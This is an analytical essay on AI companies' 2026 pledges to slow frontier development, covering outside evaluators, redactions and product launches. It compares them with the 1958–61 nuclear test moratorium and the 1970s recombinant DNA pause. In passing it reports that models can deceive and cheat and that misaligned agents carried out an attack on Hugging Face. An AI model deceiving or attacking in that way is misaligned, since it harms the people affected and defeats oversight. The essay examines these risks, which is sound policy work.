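In June, both companies had argued that a single developer should not set the pace, or could not usefully do so. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company reasoned, much as it had in February, that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to others. OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments should decide the rules, and that the pace should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

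Some observers doubted that Anthropic meant it. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to continue "full speed ahead". A condition that requires every leading company to agree is easy to support if one of them is almost certain to refuse.

By September the companies were also under pressure from their own staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The article appeared on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay,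 so Altman's interest in slowing down was not simply a reply to Anthropic.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) echoed the title of an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and linked to its website. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested that a more capable group of misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

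His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

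Providing the evaluators is the only step Anthropic promised to take on its own. The second step needs cooperation from rivals and probably government support, and the third needs cooperation from other countries. The essay's statement that "we must slow the pace" therefore committed Anthropic to much less than a reader might assume.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Musk's suggestion is quite different from Amodei's proposal, since a company could withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Neither reply endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India's *Why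 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested in February that no single company could slow down without regulation, and Google's conduct that autumn was consistent with his view.

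### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic began to keep its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR could publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic could remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

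Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, shows how much redaction can limit this arrangement. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories reported in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers.

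That is a legitimate concern for a company trying not to accelerate a race. But because of the redactions, rivals must largely trust METR's conclusions, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did disclose that the redactions were extensive and describe what kinds of evidence they covered.

Six researchers may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). By 2 December, thezvi had concluded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that letting evaluators in was good, but that the companies were not giving them the full access they had promised.

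The quality of access matters because evaluators are supposed to give each company a reason to trust the others. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is keeping a promise to slow down. Evaluators inside B would detect and report a breach 80% of the time, and never report one by mistake. If they report nothing, A should raise its estimate to:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20) ≈ 0.77

In the assurance game from the opening section, A needs a probability of at least 0.50 to hold back, so the evaluators' silence is enough to persuade it. But if they would report only 20% of breaches, because they are overworked or because B can redact their findings, the estimate rises only to:

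0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.45

A would then still deploy. Evaluators with weak access could therefore publish honest reports and yet fail to make mutual restraint possible.

### Launches between the pledges

The companies kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI followed within hours with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

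| Date in 2026 | Pledge or pause | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman and Musk agree | |
| 22 September | | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | |
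| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | | Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses its training delay; OpenAI proposes shared limits | |

Chinese companies were launching models at a similar rate. Ten leading Chinese developers launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. NDTV put the major US companies' total at 10 to 12 or more, including variants. These counts are a poor measure of capability because a small update counts the same as a new flagship.

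A launch does not necessarily break a promise to slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei had written that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training or technical progress. A company might launch a model it finished training months earlier, or a cheaper version of one it already sells. OpenAI's Sol and Luna, for example, are faster, cheaper versions of Astra. Anthropic similarly presented Opus 5.5 as matching Fable on most tasks at a 20% lower price, and gave it Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and AI model design.

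Critics still see a breach, and they have a reasonable case. Revenue from one model helps pay for the next, and each launch gives rivals a reason to hurry. The autumn models were also more capable, as well as cheaper. Thezvi quotes figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Opus 5.5 scored 59, already ahead of Astra's 57, and Fable 5.2 scored 65. The best publicly available model therefore improved quickly in the two months after the call to slow down. Anthropic may have trained much of Fable 5.2 before September, in which case its score reflects earlier decisions.

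The dispute is hard to settle because neither Amodei nor Altman specified in September what pace would be too fast, so almost any launch is compatible with the pledge.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, describing steps Anthropic had taken alone. The company had delayed pretraining to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company was also pushing back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

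Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security in recent months and was now moving more than 100 others. These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the delay to its next model, since the staff include several of its most senior capabilities leads.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals did not slow down, the delay would use up about half its lead. The loss would be smaller if its researchers used the time to prepare a better training run.

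Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original start date or will see the new one. It also found that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties. It also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month before presenting it as an example to the industry, which it did 11 days after its shares began trading.

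Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, but this is weaker evidence that investors reward caution than it first seemed. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces index funds to buy them.

The timing and scope of the release pause are also unclear. Amodei described it as recent, but Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause either began after that launch or did not cover Fable 5.2.

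Anthropic adopted another rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The effect depends on how often a company trains such a model. With three a year, the waiting would total 42 days under Anthropic's rule and 180 to 270 days under the proposed law. Research would continue during those days with the previous model, so progress would slow only to the extent that the new model is better at research. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, which leaves room for evasion because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable.

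### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. In an OpenAI essay published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

In the essay, OpenAI describes the assurance problem, saying that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards" and that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". OpenAI would presumably hold back more readily if it could see that others were doing so, though it also has an interest in making its past restraint sound like a sacrifice.

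OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten on average (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 10. Lower scores mean better prediction. OpenAI decided to publish its own figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on internal code. The article contrasts OpenAI's plan, which relies on agreement among companies, with Amodei's proposal for a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties could block training or deployment. Amodei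 nonetheless welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common one. Neither plan would stop AI development.

Google seemed to be pressing ahead. Constantin reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement, a day before Amodei asked Congress to limit the practice.

### Antitrust, profit and China

Competition law remained an obstacle to any agreed slowdown, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company can avoid this obstacle by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its delay, or by publishing information that others are free to use, as OpenAI did with perplexity, but neither obliges a rival to respond. A law imposing the same waiting period on everyone would bind rivals without requiring an agreement between them, which is probably why Amodei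 moved from proposing coordination to proposing legislation.

Others doubt the companies' motives. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules for frontier developers favour incumbents who can afford lawyers and would help them shut out newcomers. He also objected that Amodei, who says much about controlling AI, says nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. The first objection has some merit, since a newcomer that reached the frontier would face costs the incumbents had already absorbed. But in the short term, a waiting period would mainly affect Anthropic and its closest rivals.

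Commercial interest may also explain why OpenAI was willing to discuss slowing down. Siddiqui reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Such a shortage would reduce what OpenAI gave up by pausing a training run, because it might be able to use some of the freed capacity to serve customers. However, OpenAI's security failures more directly explain the pauses it actually made.

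President Trump objects to slowing down because "whoever wins AI, wins". In his second essay, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A six-week delay by every US company would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day stop between a quarter and a half. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States could keep its lead through one such delay, but not many.

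Amodei combines pacing AI development with measures to slow China, including restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft and distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that this objection is weaker. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China.

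### What bound the companies

OpenAI had the clearest rule in advance for its work on Astra. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and Axios reported in August that the company would slow development until those safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI says it did so. For the broader pauses, the only earlier condition Altman cited was that OpenAI would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. OpenAI did act, and gave something up to do so, but nobody else could have said when the condition was met.

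In November, Anthropic did more alone than its June argument against unilateral pauses had suggested it would. Tech Trenches writes that the new pledge "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", since Anthropic decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic's February policy requires a delay when the company has a clear lead, but the November delay was apparently not made under that requirement. Constantin reports that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, so the requirement may now apply to its models. However, Amodei described a race between close rivals, which implies that Anthropic does not think it has a clear lead.

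Anthropic has partly kept its promise to admit evaluators, which was the easiest to check. OpenAI made the same promise, and both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, later signed a White House accord that provides for independent evaluation. So rivals matched the part of Anthropic's restraint that did not require them to give up a product. But when OpenAI stopped training in September, neither Anthropic nor Google announced that it would do the same, and both launched stronger models before the end of November.

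## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them within days of one another. Without a treaty, each government relied on public statements about what it would do and what would release it from its promise. The arrangement lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. The AI companies that paused work in 2026 never did so together, so the moratorium can show what may happen after rivals achieve mutual restraint.

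### Suspensions without a treaty

Both sides claimed to have moved first. In September 1961, Australia's prime minister, Menzies, traced Western proposals back to July 1957 (*Statement by the Prime Minister*). The Soviet government pointed to 31 March 1958, when it announced that it was unilaterally ending its tests. The United States and Britain kept testing. According to the Soviet count that Sobolev (1958) sent to the United Nations (*Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*), the United States alone exploded about fifty more bombs over the next seven months.

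In August 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a control system could detect nuclear tests. President Dwight Eisenhower responded on 22 August with his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). He offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He would extend the halt year by year if inspections worked and the two sides made progress on wider arms control.

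The Soviet government rejected the offer of a one-year halt and demanded a permanent end to testing. It argued that a year was just long enough to analyse the last series of tests and prepare the next, so the Americans would be giving up nothing. It had already resumed its own tests in September and now claimed the right to continue until it had matched the number of American and British explosions since March.

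The United States and Britain stopped testing when the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, although the Americans had not finished their series. The Soviet Union tested again in the first week of November, which Eisenhower had said would end his commitment. On 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he said that the Soviet action "relieves the United States from any obligation", but that the American suspension would continue "for the time being". He added that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop testing soon.

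The Soviet tests then stopped, apparently well short of the number the government had claimed. Eisenhower's patience may have helped, because it let the Soviet Union join the halt without signing anything. The Soviet Union may also have finished the tests it wanted for the time being. In either case, Eisenhower had treated his condition for resuming tests as permission rather than an obligation, and he chose not to resume.

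The promises became clearer in August 1959, then less equal. Eisenhower extended the American halt to 31 December, and Britain did the same. On 28 August the Soviet government promised not to resume "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", as quoted in The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). Only a Western resumption would free it from the pledge. *Time* pointed out that the Americans now had to either take the blame for testing first or let the suspension continue.

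In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. From January 1960, therefore, the United States had promised only to give notice, while the Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the West did, and neither country tested for another 20 months.

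### France as an outside trigger

France, a NATO ally of the United States and Britain, took no part in the Geneva talks and had not promised to refrain from testing. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and conducted more tests afterward.

Whether this released the Soviet Union from its 1959 pledge depends on how one reads it. France was a Western power in the ordinary sense, but a country that has never tested cannot "resume" testing, and the same Soviet statement named only the American and British governments as partners for an agreement. The pledge did not clearly cover a country testing for the first time, although France's nuclear ambitions were publicly known.

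The Soviet government did not resume testing in 1960, but by its own account it repeatedly warned that it would have to if France did not stop. Its ambassador to the United Nations, Zorin (1961), submitted two statements of its full argument for circulation in *Письмо постоянного представителя Союза Советских Социалистических Республик от 14 сентября 1961 г*. In the first, dated 31 August 1961, the government asked Western readers whether NATO would have accepted Czechoslovakia testing thermonuclear weapons while every other power abstained. In the second, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev accused the allies of dividing the work, with the Americans and British prolonging the negotiations while France exploded one device after another. He added that a new American agreement with France on military uses of atomic energy had removed any doubt that the results would be shared.

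The complaint was reasonable in principle, since a promise between two sides not to test is worth less if one side's ally can test on its behalf. But it is weaker as an explanation of the Soviet decision, because the Soviet government waited 18 months after the first French test and conceded that the French explosions were still relatively small.

American intelligence agencies gave other reasons for the Soviet decision to resume testing in a secret assessment of 7 September 1961, published by the State Department's historians as *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought that the Soviet military had growing technical reasons to test, the most urgent probably being missile defence. Soviet leaders had apparently expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. By July or August that looked unlikely, and the Western allies were standing firm in a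 dispute over the status of Berlin. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in late July to test, partly to intimidate the West. They did not list France among the motives. These were an adversary's inferences, but the agencies were writing for their own government and had less reason than either side's spokesmen to slant their account.

The French tests therefore look more like a justification than the main cause, though they may have strengthened the case of those in Moscow who wanted to test. When a commitment depends on what outsiders do, any participant can cite an outsider's actions as a reason to leave when convenient. OpenAI's clause on rivals could be used the same way, because any developer's release could activate it, even if that developer has made no promises.

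### The break

By the summer of 1961 the Geneva talks were close to failure. In 1958 the Soviet government had objected when the Americans tied a test ban to progress on disarmament. In June 1961 it proposed such a link itself, and its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, was still defending the link that autumn, according to United Nations records.

The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the decision to resume nuclear testing at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August (31 August in Moscow). According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the American government knew in advance through intelligence and replied about two hours later. Kennedy, who had succeeded Eisenhower as president in January, called the Soviet justification a "pretext". The Soviet statement also announced designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

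The first Soviet test, on 1 September, had a yield of 16 kilotons. Two days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed that the three powers immediately stop testing in the atmosphere, where explosions spread radioactive fallout. On 5 September, before the Soviet government had answered, Kennedy ordered underground tests. Khrushchev rejected the proposal on 9 September and complained that Kennedy had not waited for a reply. The United States exploded a low-yield device under the Nevada desert on 15 September. The same day, Kennedy said his government had announced ten Soviet tests, three of them in the megaton range.

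On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested and roughly 3,000 times as powerful as the device tested on 1 September. By one later count, the Soviet Union conducted 57 tests in 1961 and 78 in 1962. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

### How preparation set the pace

| Event | Date | Time after the first Soviet test | Preparation beforehand |
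|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test | 1 September 1961 | | Work at test sites for many months |
| First American underground test | 15 September 1961 | 14 days | Shafts and tunnels in Nevada, by Khrushchev's account |
| 50-megaton Soviet test | 30 October 1961 | 59 days | Design announced in August |
| First new American atmospheric tests | April 1962 | More than seven months | Little standing capacity |

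If American intelligence dated the decision correctly, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing only about five weeks after deciding to do so. It could move that quickly because it had prepared its test sites during the moratorium.

The American government had also thought about readiness but had done less about it. Bankhardt (1959), who drafted a statement for the Atomic Energy Commission the day after Eisenhower's December announcement, noted that people were already asking how ready the country was to resume. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the dominant arms control question when Kennedy took office was whether to resume testing at all. Yet the document list in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961* shows that the White House was still asking the Commission for a standby plan on 8 August 1961. On 16 August, two weeks before the Soviet announcement,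 the Air Force disbanded its permanent unit for atmospheric tests.

An atmospheric test requires aircraft and many instruments as well as a bomb, and the United States had to reassemble much of this. Underground testing was easier to restart because the country had maintained the ability to do it.

The delay was probably more a political problem than a military one. On 31 August Kennedy (1961) described the American stockpile as "wholly adequate" for the country's defence. The intelligence agencies thought it very unlikely that new Soviet designs could enter service within a few months. A delay of several years would have been more serious, because each side used tests to improve later weapons.

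Preparing to resume testing also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. Khrushchev cited the Nevada tunnels as proof that the Americans had always meant to resume, and the Americans could say the same about the Soviet sites. A government that wants only insurance may dig the same tunnels as one that plans to break its promise, so its rivals have to guess its intentions.

### The fallback plan of 1963

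The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. The National Security Archive (2003) concludes that the pressures to test that had ended the moratorium also shaped the treaty.

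The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, would support the treaty only with four safeguards:

- a vigorous and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and following foreign nuclear programmes

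Kennedy accepted the safeguards and gave the Senate written assurances. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September. The government then set up a Test Readiness Program to maintain the technology and infrastructure for atmospheric testing. The third safeguard is a fairly pure example of a fallback plan, because its trigger was specified and the response was funded in advance.

Supporters could argue that this readiness made the treaty safe to sign. The prisoner's dilemma in the opening section shows why. Suppose its payoffs are monthly and each government looks a year ahead. Mutual restraint is worth 3 × 12 = 36 to each side. If one side breaks out and the other takes *L* months to respond, the first gets 4 a month while it tests alone and 1 a month afterwards:

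4*L* + 1(12 − *L*) = 12 + 3*L*

Breaking out beats restraint only if the other side's response time, *L*, is more than eight months. If the other side can respond in two months, the total payoff from breaking out falls to 18, half the value of restraint. The payoffs are invented, so the eight-month threshold has no historical meaning, but a faster response makes a surprise breakout less rewarding whatever the exact numbers. It also limits the loss to the side that kept its word.

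The benefit was also political, since senators who remembered 1961 could vote for the treaty without expecting the country to be caught unprepared again. It is hard to say how many needed that reassurance. The treaty required two thirds of those voting, so it would have failed only if 15 supporters had changed sides. Open opposition from the Joint Chiefs might have moved that many.

The opposing argument is that the safeguards kept the arms race going. Khrushchev had made a version of this argument in September 1961, when he rejected the Kennedy–Macmillan proposal to ban only atmospheric tests. He said such a ban would give people dangerous illusions that the arms race was ending while governments went on improving their weapons underground. His government signed such a ban two years later, and his prediction about testing proved correct. Of the 715 tests the Soviet Union carried out up to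 1990, almost 500 were underground, nearly all of them after the treaty. In the United States, the first safeguard made vigorous underground testing one of the conditions for ratification.

These arguments are largely about different safeguards. Underground testing let the competition in weapon design continue. Staying ready for atmospheric tests cost money and preserved a group of specialists with an interest in resuming, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever tested in the atmosphere again, even though France continued such tests until 1974 and China, which first tested in 1964, continued until 1980. Testing by other countries was evidently not enough to end their restraint. However, the treaty was easier to keep than the moratorium because each side could still do most of the testing it wanted.

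### How far the comparison with AI goes

Two governments controlled most of the world's nuclear testing, and either could end the moratorium or keep most of it in place. AI has more leading developers, in more than one country, so more of them could stay outside a moratorium, as France did.

Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion within days. Underground tests were harder to detect, and American intelligence considered whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the moratorium. Training an AI model is more like preparing a test site than exploding a bomb, because a rival may learn of it only when the product appears. A moratorium on training would therefore need inspections from the start, whereas the nuclear moratorium lasted nearly three years without them.

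Finally, a government that held back from testing lost knowledge and perhaps prestige, but it did not lose revenue or customers to its rival, as an AI company that holds back can. On the other hand, each government feared for its country's survival, which gave it a stronger reason to distrust the other than commercial rivals usually have.

### Who kept to their conditions

In August 1958, the American government offered to suspend nuclear tests once talks began, on the condition that the Soviet Union did not test. The Soviet Union tested within days of the start of the talks. Eisenhower said publicly that this released the United States from its commitment, but he continued the suspension. Two days before the commitment expired in December 1959, he announced that the United States would be free to resume testing and promised to give notice before it did. Kennedy kept that promise in 1961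 by publicly ordering new tests ten days before the first one.

The Soviet government also stated its condition for resuming tests beforehand, in terms other governments could easily check. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested when the Soviet Union resumed, so on the most natural reading the condition had not been met. The best evidence that the Soviet government had revised its pledge openly is its warnings about France, but it warned only that it might have to resume testing and did not withdraw the pledge. After the first French test, it could have announced that it no longer considered itself bound, as Eisenhower had done less than two months before.

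## The race to clone the insulin gene under safety rules, 1974–1978

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding safety rules. Three groups working under those rules then raced to make bacteria produce human insulin. Most of these scientists depended on a funder that could punish them, unlike the governments that suspended nuclear tests, which no authority could sanction.

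### The technique and the pause

Biologists use enzymes to cut DNA at particular points. They can join a cut piece, such as an animal gene, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid passes the gene to its descendants, which may make the protein the gene encodes. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford pioneered this method in 1973.

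Scientists usually cloned DNA in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with harmful bacteria. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published on 26 July, warned that new DNA might spread through such exchanges, with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They said only that scientists should not "lightly" undertake experiments with other animal genes, so they did not ask anyone to give up cloning insulin.

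The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the DNA spreading. Berg and colleagues conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, the people best placed to profit from ignoring the pause.

Other scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, says more cautiously that there are no known violations.

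About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), a particular concern was whether the pause should end. As the meeting closed, an NIH advisory committee adopted the meeting's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. The purely voluntary phase therefore lasted only about seven months, although histories often describe a two-year moratorium that ended with the guidelines.

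The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required something like a military germ-warfare laboratory. They also required the NIH director to certify a plasmid before scientists could use it, even if the advisory committee had already approved it.

### San Francisco: breach and repair

William Rutter's and Howard Goodman's laboratories at UCSF wanted to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. They preferred pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to use than the certified ones. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, who did the cloning, heard by telephone that NIH had approved the plasmid, and he started work.

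| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | NIH's advisory committee provisionally approves pBR322 |
| 4 February | UCSF researchers learn that the director has not certified it |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the insulin gene |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 18 April | NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9 |
| 9 May | Rutter submits a paper that reports using pMB9 |
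| 23 May | UCSF announces the first cloning of a mammalian gene |
| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | The journal *Science* reveals the breach |
| November | A Senate subcommittee questions Rutter |

Ullrich said he had not known that approval and certification were different. This is believable, because he had been in the country for only six months and a colleague made the same mistake with the growth hormone gene. But it does not explain why the researchers kept growing and examining their existing clones after 4 February, though they made no new ones.

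Rutter told an NIH deputy director about the problem in an informal call. He later testified that the call was meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The team then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with pMB9. Inquiries by UCSF and NIH ended without further action.

Evidence from a later patent case suggests that the repair was incomplete. In December 1995 a federal judge found that the team had kept DNA from the pBR322 experiments and published data from it as if it came from pMB9 (decision reprinted in Cook-Deegan). The judge relied partly on Walter Gilbert, who compared the team's notes with its paper and testified that three of the four published pieces of DNA were unlikely to recur in a second experiment. Gilbert had led the rival group at Harvard, but Ullrich agreed with him about one of the three.

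The judge also found that Rutter "was not candid" when he told senators that commercial interests had not driven the work. Goodman had approached the drug company Eli Lilly and a new biotechnology company, Genentech, within two weeks of the cloning. His notes of a call to Genentech read "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." In 1997 an appeals court did not overturn the finding about the plasmid, but ruled that misreporting it did not make the patent unenforceable, because the misreporting would not have affected the patent examiner's decision.

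Waiting for pMB9 would have delayed Ullrich's start by about three months. The race between laboratories was close, and that delay was apparently enough to make the researchers reluctant to discard a result they already had.

### Harvard: costly compliance

Gilbert's group faced more obstacles. Harvard's home city, Cambridge, banned the research until early 1977 while a citizens' committee studied its safety. Harvard's P3 laboratory was still unfinished in 1978, and Gilbert used one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978). After *Science* exposed UCSF's breach, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were questioning how the UCSF group had finished so quickly when Harvard was taking much longer.

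By the summer of 1978 Gilbert's group had bacteria that made rat insulin. The next step was to clone the human gene, for which the rules required P4 containment. Four of the researchers spent a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre. Biogen, a company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls changing all his clothes, showering on the way in and out, and having gas masks at hand in case the alarm went off.

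The experiment failed because a trace of dried rat DNA had got into the human material while the group was preparing for the trip (*Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, The Harvard Crimson, 1978). The group planned to recognise the human gene by its tendency to stick to a piece of the rat gene, as Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, so rat DNA would have been mistaken for the human gene. By the time the researchers discovered the contamination, they had too little of their month left to start again. It did much more damage because of the rules, although they didn't cause it, since a group working in its own laboratory could have repeated the experiment.

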